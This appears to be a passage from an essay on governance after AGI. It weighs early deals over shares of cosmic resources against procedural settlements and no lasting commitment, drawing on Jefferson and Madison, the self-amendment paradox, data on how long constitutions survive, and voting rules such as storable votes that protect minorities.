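A group that could never win has no such insurance to offer. If A and B each have an even chance of taking everything and C has none, A and B can insure each other and ignore C. Forethought compares early deals to a "veil of ignorance", the thought experiment in which people choose rules for a society without knowing their own place in it. The economist John Harsanyi argued that they would choose whatever maximised a weighted sum of everyone's welfare, while Rawls thought they would protect the worst off. Forethought's author admits that the real veil is only partial, and in this example A knows that it is not C.

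But A doesn't know which values will have powerful supporters in a hundred years. If it thinks there is a one in five chance that its own values will be as marginal by then as C's are now, it has a selfish reason to want a rule that gives every value system a share. So C should want to negotiate while A still takes that possibility seriously.

### Keeping the bargain

A power that becomes able to take everything has little to fear from sanctions or a bad reputation, so an early agreement on shares needs stronger enforcement than most treaties do. One option in the Forethought essay is for the two powers to grow in step, with each punishing small violations by the other. This works only if each can observe the other's capabilities, no single violation can be decisive, and both care enough about future cooperation. It would fail if one side could build a decisive technology in secret. The United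 States and the Soviet Union did something similar in the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, which limited their missile defences so that each remained vulnerable to the other.

The essay also suggests that the powers could hand enforcement to AI systems, either by installing the terms in their own systems or by jointly building a neutral force strong enough to deter both. Like treaty bots, this depends on unproven verification methods. The author is "more hopeful than not" that some mixture would hold. Deals between great powers seem to the author the most promising and the least tractable of those in the essay.

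### Bets on how much there will be and on what matters

Individuals can make early deals too, and courts can enforce some of them. In one of Forethought's examples, Annie and Bob are equally likely to face a rich future, in which each has 100 units, or a poor one, in which each has 10. Annie has linear values and Bob has logarithmic ones. Bob promises Annie 30 units in the rich future, and she promises him 8 in the poor one. Annie's average rises from 55 units to 66. Bob's falls from 55 to 44, but he prefers the deal because it reduces his risk. He values it as much as a guaranteed 35.5 units, compared with 31.6 before.

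C could make a similar deal with A if C wants as much wilderness as possible and A mostly wants security. C would insure A against a poor future in exchange for owning more of the stars in a rich one. C would have to accept being very poor if the stars turned out to be unreachable, as Annie does with her 2 remaining units.

The law may limit bets over future resources. If governments auction space resources, people can put money in escrow now and let the winner use it to buy stars. If governments instead give every citizen a free claim, most future wealth will arrive as a windfall, and people would have to bet with income they do not yet have. Courts in most common-law countries generally will not enforce a promise to hand over income from a contract that does not exist yet. If nobody can own the resources, people could still trade political support, though selling votes is illegal in most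 democracies.

Other deals would depend on moral discoveries. Suppose Ava and Ben have 50 units each, and there is a 10 percent chance that the best outcome is the one with the most total welfare. Ava thinks each unit would then do 100 times as much good. Ben values each unit the same either way. He promises Ava all 50 of his units if this view proves correct, and she promises him 6 of hers if it does not. Ben's expected holding rises slightly, from 50 to 50.4 units, while Ava's expected impact nearly doubles, from 545 to 1,039.6.

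Forethought points out that such gains have a ceiling. Ava can at most double her holding by buying out Ben. In a large market where few people shared her motives, she could multiply her influence about tenfold by moving everything into an outcome with a one in ten chance. Raising the stakes from 100 times to a million times would hardly change that.

Someone also has to declare who won. Forethought suggests that Ava and Ben could name an AI model as arbiter, agree on the exact question in advance, and cancel the bet if the model reaches no verdict. If Leibo and colleagues are right that good reflection need not lead everyone to the same ethics, two well-designed arbiters might disagree, and the choice between them could decide the bet. C has particular reason to be careful, because an arbiter that learned its moral judgment mostly from A and B might rule against wilderness, and C would lose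 the share it had staked.

### Separate shares or one compromise

The parties could also pool everything and follow a single plan that gives some weight to each of them. Peter Barnett, an AI governance researcher, has suggested that separate shares may serve everyone better than such a compromise. C's wish for wilderness shows how that could be true. If A and B build on 85 percent of every region, no region is wild, and C gets almost nothing it values. If they instead build on all of 85 units and leave the other 15 alone, they have as much as before and C has 15 units of wilderness.

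Blending works better for other values. Suppose C mainly wants nobody to create digital minds that suffer, and a rule against it would still leave A and B with 99 percent of what they want. Applying that rule to all 100 units would give C everything it asked for. Separate shares would leave A and B with 85 percent, and C could prevent suffering only in its own territory.

A commenter, OscarD, argued for blending between great powers in response to *Should we make grand deals about post-AGI outcomes?* (finm, 2026), the author's summary of the Forethought essay. The essay favours a divided world partly because rival systems could learn from each other and trade. OscarD worries more about war, threats and a wasteful scramble for resources, and would prefer the United States and China to build one superintelligence together, with each having some influence over its goals. Compromise may be easier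 inside one agent than between two. But the minority would depend entirely on how the builders set up that agent, and would have no territory of its own if they got it wrong.

Separate shares can capture some of the benefits of blending through what Toby Ord calls moral trade, which is exchange made possible by differences in moral views. His *Moral Trade* (2015) gives the example of a vegetarian who gives money to fight poverty if someone who cares more about poverty stops eating meat in return. Each thinks the world has improved. Similarly, C could offer A 2 of its 15 units to keep A's 45 free of suffering minds. If this restraint is as bad for A as losing 1 unit, A gains by accepting, and C gets something it cares about more than the 2 units. The original shares then matter mainly as something to bargain with and need not determine how anyone finally uses the resources. C therefore has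 a reason to want a share even if its values are linear and it gains nothing from insurance.

Ord also discusses why such trades are difficult. C has to know that A is keeping its promise and that A would otherwise have created those minds. A might even threaten to create them just to get something from C in return for stopping. Distance makes cheating harder to punish. In an example from Forethought's *A nightwatchman on every probe*, Earl has spent 2 million years running "hedonium", matter arranged to produce as much pleasure as possible, as his side of a bargain with Andy. If Earl discovers that Andy has been cheating, he can stop, but Andy has already had 2 million years of what he wanted. News of the fraud may take even longer to reach Andy's other trading partners. The essay proposes superintelligent surveillance of the probes that settlers send out as a remedy, so even this kind of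 free trade would need a very durable authority.

### Tickets to the galaxies

The most detailed picture of an early allocation is in the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, a scenario that Thomas Larsen, Daniel Kokotajlo and four colleagues published in July 2026. They recommend the scenario rather than predict it. In it, the United States and China agree in 2029 not to race to superintelligence, and humanity delays building it until 2040. An epilogue and a Space Governance Supplement describe what happens to the rest of the universe. Scott Alexander, who wrote some of the scenario, explains in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026) that the team took this material out of the main text because they feared policymakers in Washington would find auctions of galaxies too strange.

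In the epilogue, everyone receives a ticket to a share of the reachable universe. On MacAskill and Moorhouse's estimate, an equal split among 8 billion people would give each a little more than one galaxy. Rules against slavery and torture apply everywhere, and people can sell their claims. The supplement also considers making people wait before they sell, reserving a tenth of the resources for those who behaved altruistically, and releasing the resources in stages over centuries.

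Critics object that free sale would make today's inequality permanent, because people with more wealth on Earth could buy other people's galaxies and keep them for as long as the property rights lasted. The epilogue accepts this on the grounds that even the poorest would be rich by present standards. The critics answer that people would mostly be giving up time alive. A mansion soon becomes big enough, but someone with a thousand galaxies has about a thousand times as much energy to stay alive on as someone with one. They also warn that people who expect wealth to freeze when AGI arrives will take reckless risks to get rich beforehand. The supplement raises a similar concern, that people who expect a division by bargaining power will spend the AI transition competing for position.

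The resulting inequality would depend on how many people sell their tickets. A commenter on *AI 2040 Plan A*, the Alignment Forum post announcing the scenario, doubted that there was enough money on Earth to buy more than a small minority of them. Forethought discusses a discouraging precedent from Russia in the 1990s, when the government gave every citizen an equal voucher for a share of the national wealth. Most people were struggling with hyperinflation and knew little about shares, so they sold at once for trivial sums, and a few insiders ended up with the assets. People in the AI 2040 scenario would be much less desperate, because by 2035 they each receive a dividend worth $1.6 million a year. But they might know even less about the value of a galaxy than Russians knew about shares in an oil company, and a waiting period would help only if they used it to find out.

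One of the scenario's authors, replying to a different question about the epilogue, wrote that by this stage people should mostly be handing such problems to AIs, which might be philosophically competent enough to solve nearly all of them. The scenario included particular solutions to make it concrete. On this reading, the tickets illustrate what the AIs might choose, and humanity commits in advance to something closer to a procedure. C would then have no guarantee of a ticket until the AIs had finished thinking.

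In *On Owning Galaxies*, Simon Lermen calls the belief that property rights will survive superintelligence a failure of imagination. If he is right, no share is safe. But a guaranteed vote and a right to leave also need someone to enforce them, so his argument does not favour procedures over shares.

### Latecomers and mistakes

Forethought's basic argument for early deals is that everyone who signs expects to benefit and nobody else is worse off. The second claim is doubtful if people who do not exist yet have a claim to the resources. If a group D forms thirty years after the signing, around a value nobody holds today, A, B and C will already own all 100 units, and D will get nothing unless one of them gives or sells it something. Children face the same problem under ordinary property law, but a parliament can tax their elders, whereas a settlement designed to last millions of years might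 rule out such taxes.

Mistakes would persist as well. Shares that matched the population when the agreement was signed may not match it a century later. Fixed quotas for national groups have the same familiar problem. The owners may also refuse to learn. In the discussion of *AI 2040 Plan A*, one commenter expected that even dogmatic settlers would change their views within a few hundred years. Another replied that believers could tell their AI assistants to keep them faithful, and that others would copy them to prove their loyalty.

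Making shares tradable corrects only some of this. Trade moves resources to people who value them more and can pay, but D has nothing to pay with, and C's members may sell for too little. A ban on sales would protect them from that, but it would also prevent the moral trades that keep the original division from being final. Forethought's compromise is to cap how much of their future claim each person could commit, for example at a tenth. Forethought also suggests tests of understanding before anyone may sign, and clauses that cancel a deal if a later AI model judges that it was a mistake given what people knew at the time. The model would have to distinguish such mistakes from bad luck, and everyone who had lost a bet would have a reason to claim it was a mistake.

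Conditional shares do more for latecomers. The three groups could take 36, 32 and 12 units and keep 20 in reserve for parties that do not exist yet. C would give up 3 units under this arrangement. But if the reserve were divided by head count, copies could claim most of it, just as they could dominate a vote, so someone would have to decide which newcomers counted as new parties. In a comment on finm's summary, Owen Cotton-Barratt asks why, if future judges can be trusted to cancel bad deals, we shouldn't agree only on general principles of exchange and let wiser people work out the terms. That would turn the share settlement into a procedural one, and C would again have to trust whoever interpreted the principles.

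The parties can agree on shares of some resources now and leave the rest open. Suppose the two evenly matched powers divide only 10 of the 100 units now, 5 each, and the eventual winner takes the other 90. The winner ends up with 95 units and the loser with 5. With square-root values, this prospect is worth about 6.0 to each power, compared with 5 for the pure gamble and 7.1 for the full split, so fixing a tenth of the resources provides nearly half of the benefit of insurance. The first few units add the most value because they matter most to a party that would otherwise have nothing. C's proportional part of that first tenth would be 1.5 units, which would be valuable if C's needs were modest but a poor substitute for 15 if it wanted as much wilderness as possible.

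## The case for making no lasting commitment

Shares and procedures would both bind people who were not there to agree to them. Some critics think nobody has the right to bind them, a moral objection much older than AI. Others think any authority strong enough to do so would be more dangerous than the outcomes it was meant to prevent.

### Jefferson's nineteen years

In a letter dated 6 September 1789 (*Thomas Jefferson to James Madison*), Jefferson asked whether one generation has a right to bind another. He thought it self-evident that the earth belongs "in usufruct" to the living, meaning that they may use it and enjoy what it produces but do not own it. He argued that if a man could pledge his land to pay his debts after his death, he could spend several generations' income, and the land would belong to the dead. A generation has no more rights than its members have, so it cannot pledge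 later generations' income either.

To turn the principle into a number of years, Jefferson used a table by the French naturalist Buffon that listed the ages at which 23,994 people had died. He imagined a society where that many people are born every year and die at those ages. Half of the people over 21 alive on any given day would be dead 18 years and 8 months later, which he rounded to 19 years. By then, he argued, most of the people who made a decision have died and it no longer has authority. Enforcing a law or constitution any longer is "an act of force, and not of right".

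Jefferson argued that later generations cannot rely on repeal to remove laws they dislike, because the people cannot assemble themselves, they are unequally represented, their representatives are sometimes corrupt, and factions capture the legislature. A bad law may therefore survive even when most people oppose it. A time limit would end such a law unless it won fresh support.

His limit depends on people dying. If the AI transition brings much longer lives, or digital minds that never die, most of the signers might live indefinitely and their agreement would never expire. The agreement could instead lapse when newcomers outnumber the signers, but if minds can copy themselves, that might happen within months.

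The letter also points to a risk in C. Jefferson wrote that where a society has made no rules for dividing land, the first occupants take it. When a farmer died, those were usually his wife and children. If there were no rules for dividing the stars, whoever had the fastest ships would take them.

### Madison on debts, gaps and silence

Madison replied in February 1790, in *James Madison to Thomas Jefferson*, that the idea was a great one but did not fit human affairs in all respects. He argued that a constitution that expired on a fixed date might leave the country without a government for a time. Frequent revision would create factions, and no government would last long enough to earn the respect that comes with age. Most property rights depend on ordinary laws, so if the legislature failed to renew those laws in time, the rights would vanish, and people who wanted the old distribution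 back would fight people who wanted a new one. Property would lose value as the expiry date approached.

Madison's argument about debts is one of principle. The living have a natural claim only to the earth in its natural state, so if they also enjoy improvements that the dead made, they owe something in return. Debts are fair to pass on as long as they don't exceed what the dead gave their successors. A debt that paid for repelling an invasion can be passed on, for example, because the grandchildren would have suffered from the conquest too.

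If people gain a right to a resource only by improving it, people today have no right to divide up distant galaxies for their descendants, because nobody has improved one. But a generation that gave up decades of growth to avoid a catastrophe might have a different kind of claim. It could fairly ask the next generation to honour the treaty that made the sacrifice possible.

Madison's deepest argument is that a majority can bind a minority only if everyone first agreed to majority rule, because nature imposes no such duty. People born later never agreed to it, so unless their silence counts as assent, no vote binds them, and each new adult would have to approve every law afresh. This is a problem for Jefferson, whose calculation assumes that a majority may bind everyone for 19 years. But silence is evidence of assent only where people can safely object, so it would be weak evidence in a society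 whose AI police could detect and stop every protest before it began.

In *On What We Owe the Future, part 6*, the philosopher Eric Schliesser (2023) objects that MacAskill and his movement presume to act as humanity's legislators, though neither living nor future people have authorised them. He also doubts that their openness is neutral. MacAskill wants the values that guide the future to be open-minded and exploratory, but many people hold closed and cautious views and intend to keep them. A procedure designed to reward moral exploration would put these people at a disadvantage, even though theirs may be the minority values it is supposed to protect.

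### The danger of a guardian

The economist Robin Hanson makes a more practical objection in *Long Reflection Is Crazy Bad Idea* (2021) to the long reflection, a proposal to put off irreversible changes for centuries or longer. He points out that irreversible change is ordinary. Many people make small choices that push in the same direction, and within a few decades the results are too hard to undo. Governments trying to prevent a nuclear war or a pandemic have to stop only a few exceptional events, but preventing *all* irreversible change would require some body to control a large part of what everyone does. Hanson thinks that such a body would deserve the name "world government".

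It might also never step down, in which case the period meant to keep options open would itself become a lock-in. After centuries of debate, people would be used to a static world, and many would think it ideal. If ending the arrangement required a strong consensus, a small group could block the change, and C would have reason to do so because it wants space left alone.

*MacAskill on Value Lock-In* (2022), Hanson's review of *What We Owe the Future*, applies the same worry to milder proposals. He distinguishes two ways values might stop changing. An immortal power could take over the world and freeze its own values, or competition among many groups could gradually favour whichever values are fittest. Hanson doubts that AI would bring about the first by itself. Firms, cities and nations can last indefinitely, yet their values change, and software decays too. He thinks a takeover would require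 one AI system to outgrow everyone else very quickly, which he considers unlikely. But if people created a central body to restrain competition between nations, they would be building the sort of power that could freeze values. Hanson expects values to converge much faster under such a body than under competition.

These claims are in some tension. If long-lived organisations cannot keep their values stable, a world regulator could not either, and its control would eventually weaken. But if Finnveden and colleagues are right that copying and resetting AI officials would keep a regulator's values stable, a conqueror could use the same method, and leaving everything to competition looks reckless. Hanson can still say that a regulator need not last forever to do permanent damage, since a few centuries of suppressing rivals might destroy most of the alternatives to it.

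### Why doing nothing may not keep things open

MacAskill answers, in a passage that Hanson quotes, that without any restraint the ideologies that produce the strongest armies would suppress the rest. In a passage that Schliesser quotes, he also sees an advantage in openly ruling out lock-in. If every power knows that no other can fix its values permanently, none has to race to do it first, but without commitments they have no such assurance.

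Cotton-Barratt and Raymond D (2024), in *The Choice Transition*, make a more general version of this argument. Until now, they say, forces that nobody chose, such as markets and arms races, have done most to shape history. Many people find factory farming repugnant, for example, but it grew out of millions of separate decisions to buy meat. AI could give a person or group enough foresight and coordination to control which new forces emerge, and whoever gained that control would probably never lose it. Preventing this would itself take deliberate steering on a large scale.

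Cotton-Barratt and Raymond D add that the steering need not come from a single ruler. Factions could keep competing while cooperating to prevent outcomes that none of them wanted, and a well-informed liberal democracy might do the same. This partly answers Hanson, who assumes that only something like a world government could do the steering, though such cooperation remains untested at the scale he has in mind.

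The two sides disagree less when the commitment is small. Hanson allows that people might slow change in a few areas for a limited time. Toby Ord, whose book he attacks, wanted only the minimum binding international rules needed to stop one or two countries from endangering everyone, although he was writing about preventing catastrophe, not about the reflection that would follow. *For A Deep Reflection*, a recent defence of such reflection, describes its core as a modest proposal to wait until better AI can help before making decisions of cosmic significance. Hanson's argument is strong against centuries of enforced stasis but much weaker against a single prohibition such as MacAskill's 2100 ban.

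### The rule for changing the rules

Jefferson wanted France's new constitution to bar any public debt from running for more than 19 years. If that limit expired, as he thought all laws should, the next generation could again burden its grandchildren with debt. If it did not expire, one generation would have bound all later ones. Jefferson could say that the limit was a law of nature that nobody had enacted, but someone would still have to decide whether a future parliament could remove it.

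Every system of rules faces some version of this problem. The Danish jurist Alf Ross thought that it led to a contradiction, which the philosopher Peter Suber sets out step by step (Suber, in *Self-Application*). Suppose A, B and C sign a constitution with Rule 1, under which a change is valid if and only if all three groups agree. Later they all agree to replace it with Rule 2, under which a change is valid if and only if groups containing most of the people agree. The reasoning that makes Rule 2 law seems to run as follows:

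1. A change is valid if and only if all three groups agree.
2. All three groups have agreed to Rule 2.
3. Therefore Rule 2 is valid.

But Rule 2 allows changes without the agreement of all three, which contradicts the first line. An argument is invalid if its premises are consistent with each other and its conclusion contradicts one of them.

Ross argues that even if the two rules are never in force at the same time, Rule 2 gets its authority from Rule 1, so the argument relies on Rule 1 as a premise even while discarding it. His solution was an unwritten higher rule that permits changes to the amendment rule. That higher rule can never change, because nothing stands above it and it cannot change itself.

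Suber (1990), in *The Paradox of Self-Amendment in American Constitutional Law*, accepts that using an amendment clause to amend itself is contradictory, but denies that this matters. Of the 50 American states, 47 have amended their amendment clauses this way, and no court has struck down any of the changes. For Suber, law is whatever a people and its officials accept as law, and they can accept a contradiction without noticing it. He argues that a legal system can tolerate such a contradiction but not a rule that nobody can ever change. Legislators have written clauses that declare themselves unalterable, but later generations decide that they are not bound by them, and courts usually accept that decision.

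Suber also uses a distinction from the legal philosopher H.L.A. Hart. A lawmaker with *continuing* power can do anything at any time except permanently reduce that power, while a lawmaker with *self-embracing* power can also reduce its own power permanently. MacAskill's lock-out has to give later people continuing power, since they may decide anything except to stop deciding. Someone who would bind the future to nothing at all has to allow self-embracing power, which lets one generation end the freedom of all later ones. The purest version of the view therefore has a serious flaw, because it must either permit permanent commitments or forbid them permanently, and a permanent prohibition is itself a lasting commitment.

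### How long constitutions last

In practice, few rules have lasted long enough to test this. According to Elkins, Ginsburg and Melton, in *The Endurance of National Constitutions* (2009), only half of national constitutions live more than nineteen years, which happens to be Jefferson's figure. (The publisher's description of the book gives nine years. An earlier paper by the same group, *The Lifespan of Written Constitutions*, gives a mean of 17.)

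As a rough calculation, if half of all constitutions end within 19 years and the risk does not change with age, about one in 38 will last 100 years. A space treaty signed in 2030 and as durable as a typical constitution would have about an 8 percent chance of lasting until 2100, or half a percent if the publisher's figure is right. To have an even chance of lasting a million years, it would need a half-life of a million years, more than 50,000 times that of a typical constitution.

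Wars and other crises end many constitutions, and Elkins and colleagues (2007) treat the ambition of presidents and other executives as a main threat. Drafters can do little about wars, but they can choose three features that the researchers link to survival. Constitutions last longer when many groups take part in adopting them, when they are easy to amend, and when they are specific. These are correlations, and countries that are stable for other reasons may also find it easier to write inclusive constitutions.

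Norway's is the standard success. Ginsburg and Melton returned to the subject in a 2014 paper, when the Norwegian constitution turned 200. As The Local's *Norway's constitution beats US rival* (2014) reported, Norwegians had amended it 316 times, in 67 different years. The two scholars thought it a better model than the American constitution, the only older one still in force, which has none of the three features and has survived anyway. (Norway's foreign ministry funded the programme that published their paper.)

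A procedure can therefore last for two centuries, and the best-studied example lasted by changing constantly. This is weaker support for C than it seems, because a constitution can survive 316 amendments even if the 40th removes the one clause that protected a minority. A country can also replace its whole constitution and keep that clause. These figures measure how long documents last, which can differ from how long anyone stays protected.

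### What AI enforcement would change

Suber argues that a supposedly unchangeable rule fails because people and officials stop accepting it. AI officials that faithfully followed the original text would keep accepting it. They could also refuse to help an ambitious president, which would remove one of the main reasons constitutions die. Permanent procedures would then be much more feasible than history suggests.

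Ross's puzzle would become a practical problem for whoever wrote the officials' instructions. Human judges can overlook the contradiction. An AI enforcer that treated Rule 1 as unquestionable might reject Rule 2 forever, even though everyone wanted it. One that followed the current rule would enforce Rule 2 against C even if A and B had tricked C into agreeing. The builders would have to specify in advance which kinds of change were valid, and their successors might have no way to correct those choices.

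AI enforcement would also weaken drafters' incentive to make a constitution easy to amend. At present, people who cannot amend a constitution may discard it. If AI enforcement made that impossible, a rigid constitution would last as long as a flexible one, and its mistakes would last too. This is the best reason for refusing to use the technology at all, and it does not depend on Jefferson's view of the rights of the dead.

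Goldstein and Salib doubt that many people would want to use AI to make lasting commitments. Liberal societies already have contracts, legislation and elections, which bind people with varying strength and for varying lengths of time, and they see no clear reason for bargainers to prefer deals that AI makes very strong and very long. They would probably still entrench some limits on AI voting so that ordinary majorities could not remove them, since otherwise whoever could afford the most computing power might buy elections.

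The insurance argument for early shares gives a reason to want a deal that is hard to break, but not necessarily one that lasts forever. The parties could make a treaty unbreakable for thirty years and then let it lapse. But a weak party may be no stronger by then. If A controlled every spacecraft, C would be at A's mercy when the treaty ended.

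## Voice: what votes and vetoes protect

A procedural settlement could promise C a permanent vote on every decision about the 100 units. That vote may be worth far more than C's 15 percent of the population suggests, or it may be worth nothing. Its value depends on how many votes a decision needs and on who tends to vote with whom.

### Votes and power

The Banzhaf index measures how often a group can change the result of a vote. A group is critical to a winning combination of groups if its departure would turn the win into a loss. Its index is the number of winning combinations in which it is critical, divided by the total of these counts for all groups.

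Suppose A, B and C each vote as a bloc and a proposal needs a simple majority. Any of the three pairs can pass it, and so can all three groups together. Both members of each pair get a mark, because neither has a majority alone. No group gets a mark when all three vote together, because the other two would still win without it. Each group therefore has two of the six marks and an index of one third, so C has as much power as A, which is three times its size.

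If a proposal needs 60 percent, B and C can no longer win together, because they have only 55. A now gets a mark in all three winning combinations. B and C each get only one, for the combination each forms with A alone. The index is 3/5 for A and 1/5 each for B and C.

| Votes needed | Winning combinations | Index for A, B, C |
|---|---|---|
| More than 50% | AB, AC, BC, ABC | 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 |
| 60% | AB, AC, ABC | 3/5, 1/5, 1/5 |
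| 61% | AB, ABC | 1/2, 1/2, 0 |
| 86% or more | ABC | 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 |

Raising the threshold from 60 to 61 percent takes away all of C's power, because A and C together have exactly 60. Supermajority rules can therefore hurt a group as small as C, even though people often defend them as protection for minorities. Banzhaf found a real case of a powerless voter in the 1960s on the county board of Nassau, New York. One member had 21 of the 115 votes but could never change a result, because any two of the three members with the most votes had a majority, and no proposal could pass without at least two of them.

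The index is the same under simple majority and unanimity, although C can lose everything under majority rule and block everything under unanimity. It measures how the power to change results is divided, but not what happens to a group that fails to change them. It also treats every combination as equally likely. If A and B always vote together against C, C loses every vote under majority rule despite its index of one third.

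### A majority that never splits

Casella, Laslier and Macé (2017), in *Democracy for Polarized Committees*, call a group in this position a "systematic minority". Vote trading cannot help C, because A and B already win every vote and need nothing from it. A veto would let C block every proposal, but if the groups always disagree, nothing would pass.

A lottery lets C win some issues without a stalemate. Everyone votes on each issue, and an official draws one ballot at random to decide it. C would win an average of 1.5 issues out of ten, with a 20 percent chance of winning none. If the groups held a separate draw for each of the 100 units, C would get between 8 and 22 of them about 19 times in 20. A lottery over many small decisions is therefore close to a share settlement. It also gives people no reason to misrepresent their wishes, since a ballot matters only if it is drawn. But it protects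 every minority, including dangerous ones. A group with 1 percent of the votes would have a 63 percent chance of deciding at least one of 100 draws.

Storable votes let people show how much they care about each issue. Each person gets a stock of votes to divide among several issues, and the side with more votes on an issue wins it. Suppose there are 100 people, ten issues and ten votes per person. Groups A and B have 850 votes between them, and group C has 150. If A and B spread their votes evenly, they cast 85 on each issue. C can win the issue it cares about most by casting all 150 of its votes there, but it cannot win two issues, because that would take 86 votes on each, or 172 in total.

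If a strategic majority knew which issue C was targeting, it could put 151 votes there and still have almost 78 for each of the other nine. C therefore has to be unpredictable. Game theorists call this the Colonel Blotto game, in which two commanders divide their soldiers among several battlefields without seeing each other's plans.

C can protect itself quite well with a simple plan. It picks two issues at random, splits its 150 votes between them at a random point, and keeps the choice secret. If A and B cast no votes, C would win both issues. Each vote they cast on an issue, up to 150, lowers C's expected number of wins by 1/750. Their 850 votes therefore can't lower it from 2 to below about 0.87, however they distribute them. A majority that also randomises well can hold C to that figure, so C loses only a little by facing a clever opponent.

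This works only if C's members act together. If each member secretly put all ten votes on a randomly chosen issue, at least nine of the fifteen would have to pick the same one to beat 85 votes, and the chance of that is less than one in 30,000. C needs an organisation that can agree on a target and keep it secret from A and B, which may be difficult in a society where AI systems are good at surveillance and prediction.

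Storable votes also help C only if there are enough issues to vote on. Casella and colleagues show that a minority can win on some issues if the majority is no larger than the minority multiplied by the number of issues. With 15 people against 85, C needs at least six issues, and a minority of one in 100 would need 99. If one or two enormous decisions determine how space is settled, storable votes will not help C.

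Whoever writes the agenda can also decide how much a victory is worth. Suppose C wants to ban the creation of digital minds that suffer. If the ban comes up as one issue among ten, C can use its 150 votes on it and win the ban everywhere. If A and B split it into ten regional bans, C can win only one of them. Casella, Palfrey and Riezman (2005), in *Minorities and Storable Votes*, name agenda manipulation as an open question, and for C it may be the most important one.

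Wilderness poses a further difficulty because building on it is irreversible. If a lottery decides the fate of a region every year, C has to win every draw to keep it wild, but a single win by A or B is enough to develop it. The region has a 15 percent chance of surviving the first draw and about a 2 percent chance of surviving both of the first two. Occasional wins can therefore satisfy a minority that wants to create something, but not one that wants to preserve something, which needs its wins to be final.

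### Storable votes in the laboratory

Casella, Palfrey and Riezman tested storable votes on 167 students at Caltech, UCLA and Princeton. Most committees had a majority of three and a minority of two, and the two groups always wanted opposite results. Each committee voted on two proposals in turn. Everyone had one ordinary vote for each proposal and two bonus votes to use as they liked. Before each vote, each student saw on a computer how many points a win would be worth to them, from 1 to 100, so it sometimes made sense to save bonus votes for the second proposal.

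Under simple majority rule, the minority would have won nothing. With storable votes, it won about 15 percent of the time when its two members had separate priorities and 20 to 25 percent when they shared the same ones. Minority members with separate priorities earned 16 to 20 percent as much from the votes as majority members did, and those with shared priorities earned 33 to 45 percent as much. This is encouraging for C, whose members presumably agree on what matters most.

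The minority's gains did not always reduce the committee's total payoff. The researchers measured total payoffs as a share of the best possible improvement over deciding by coin toss. Storable votes did almost 10 percentage points worse than simple majority rule when priorities differed, but 2 points better when priorities were shared. The second result makes sense because the minority then tended to win when it cared a lot and the majority cared little. The students often departed from the theoretically best strategy, but the minority still gained because most students cast more votes when more was at stake.

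The experiment by Casella, Laslier and Macé was harder for the minority, because every issue was worth the same to everyone, so the minority could not count on the majority caring less about some issues. In 2015, 135 students at Columbia each distributed four balls among four urns, which represented the issues, and the group with more balls in an urn won it. Minorities half or two thirds the size of the majority won between 24 and 33 percent of the urns. Almost all minority players realized they should concentrate their balls in one or two urns. If the majority had responded perfectly to how the minority actually played, the minority would still have won at least 16 percent of the urns.

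Casella, Ehrenberg and colleagues (2008) used survey answers from student elections to estimate the effect of giving each voter one bonus vote. In *Protecting Minorities in Binary Elections*, they estimate that a minority with particularly intense preferences would have had a 15 to 30 percent chance of winning at least one contest, and that total welfare would have risen in 85 to 95 percent of those cases. Cumulative voting, a related system already in use, gives each person as many votes as there are seats and lets them cast all of their votes for one candidate. American courts have recommended it for local elections that shut minorities out. A laboratory experiment by Casella, Guo and Jiang (2021), *Cumulative Voting Increases Minority Turnout and Representation*, supports the prediction in its title.

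These results probably overstate C's prospects. The laboratory minorities made up 33 to 44 percent of their committees. Under the rules of the two-proposal experiment, a minority of 15 in 100 could cast at most 45 votes on a proposal, while the majority could cast 170 on each. The experimenters also set the agenda and enforced every result, but in a real settlement the majority might control both the agenda and enforcement.

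### Rules that take past defeats into account

Other rules compensate people who have lost a vote. In "minority voting", only those who lost the first vote may take part in the second. Biard, Diss and Larabi (2026) worry that this gives the minority too much power, and propose in *A weighted mechanism for minority voting in sequential voting* that first-round winners keep a reduced vote. If C loses the first vote, it wins the second as long as each member of A and B has less than about 18 percent of a full vote, because their 85 reduced votes are then worth less than C's 15 full votes.

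Biard and colleagues recognise that this tempts members of the majority to lose on purpose. In the three-group example, 16 of the 85 could vote against a project they support. It would still pass by 69 votes to 31, and those 16 would keep their full votes for the second round, where they would outvote C by themselves. The rule could therefore help C if members of the majority vote independently, but not if they plan ahead together.

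Longer sequences of decisions allow a more general guarantee. *Online Temporal Voting* (Borodin and Lueger, 2026) studies rules that promise a group a share of decisions in proportion to its size and to how often its members agree. If C's members agree on every decision in a sequence of 100, they are entitled to at least 15 results that some of them approve of. If they agree on only 40, they are entitled to at least six.

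Guaranteeing C a proportional share of the decisions lowers total approval, which Teh (2026), in *The Price of Proportional Representation in Temporal Voting*, measures by adding up the number of people who approve of each result. If A and B decide all 100 issues together, the total is 8,500. If C decides 15 of them, it falls to 7,450, a loss of 12 percent. A weaker guarantee, under which C gets just one decision, would reduce the total by less than 1 percent. Teh proves that the worst-case loss from the weaker guarantee disappears as the sequence of decisions gets longer, but that the loss from proportional guarantees can remain large. But the calculation gives every approval the same weight, so it probably overstates the loss if C cares much more than A and B do.

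Voters can also cheat by leaving a popular option they like off their ballot, knowing that it will win anyway. The rule will then treat them as losers who deserve compensation. Borodin and Lueger show that a simple "serial dictator" rule, under which voters take turns to decide, gives nobody a reason to lie and comes within a fixed margin of the proportional guarantee. Under this rule, C's 15 members would decide 15 issues in every 100.

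Taking turns is like a share settlement, except that the groups divide decisions instead of resources, and some decisions may be worth far more than others. If A and B control the calendar, they can schedule the decision about who may settle a galaxy for one of their own turns and leave C to name the space agency.

### The cost of agreement

A veto would protect C more reliably than any of these rules, but it would make agreement harder for everyone. *The Calculus of Consent* (1962), by the economists James Buchanan and Gordon Tullock, analyses this as a trade-off between two costs. *External costs* are the losses a person expects from decisions that others make against their wishes. These fall as more people must consent, and reach zero under unanimity, because anyone can then block a decision that would hurt them. *Decision costs* are the time and effort people spend reaching agreement.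 These rise as more people must agree, and do so steeply near unanimity, when each remaining holdout can demand large concessions.

A sensible person would choose the threshold that minimizes the sum of the two costs. Simple majority has no special status in this analysis. People might accept a low threshold for routine matters and insist on a high one for decisions that could ruin them. The number of parties also matters. If each of ten groups has a veto and independently objects to one proposal in ten, 35 percent of proposals will pass. With fifty such groups, only half a percent will.

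C's external costs fall all at once rather than gradually. If A and B vote together, they can outvote C at any threshold up to 85 percent, but not above it. A needs a threshold of only 56 percent to be safe from B and C, and B needs 61 percent to be safe from A and C, so the three groups would disagree about the rule itself. Buchanan and Tullock answer that people should choose rules before they know which side they will be on.

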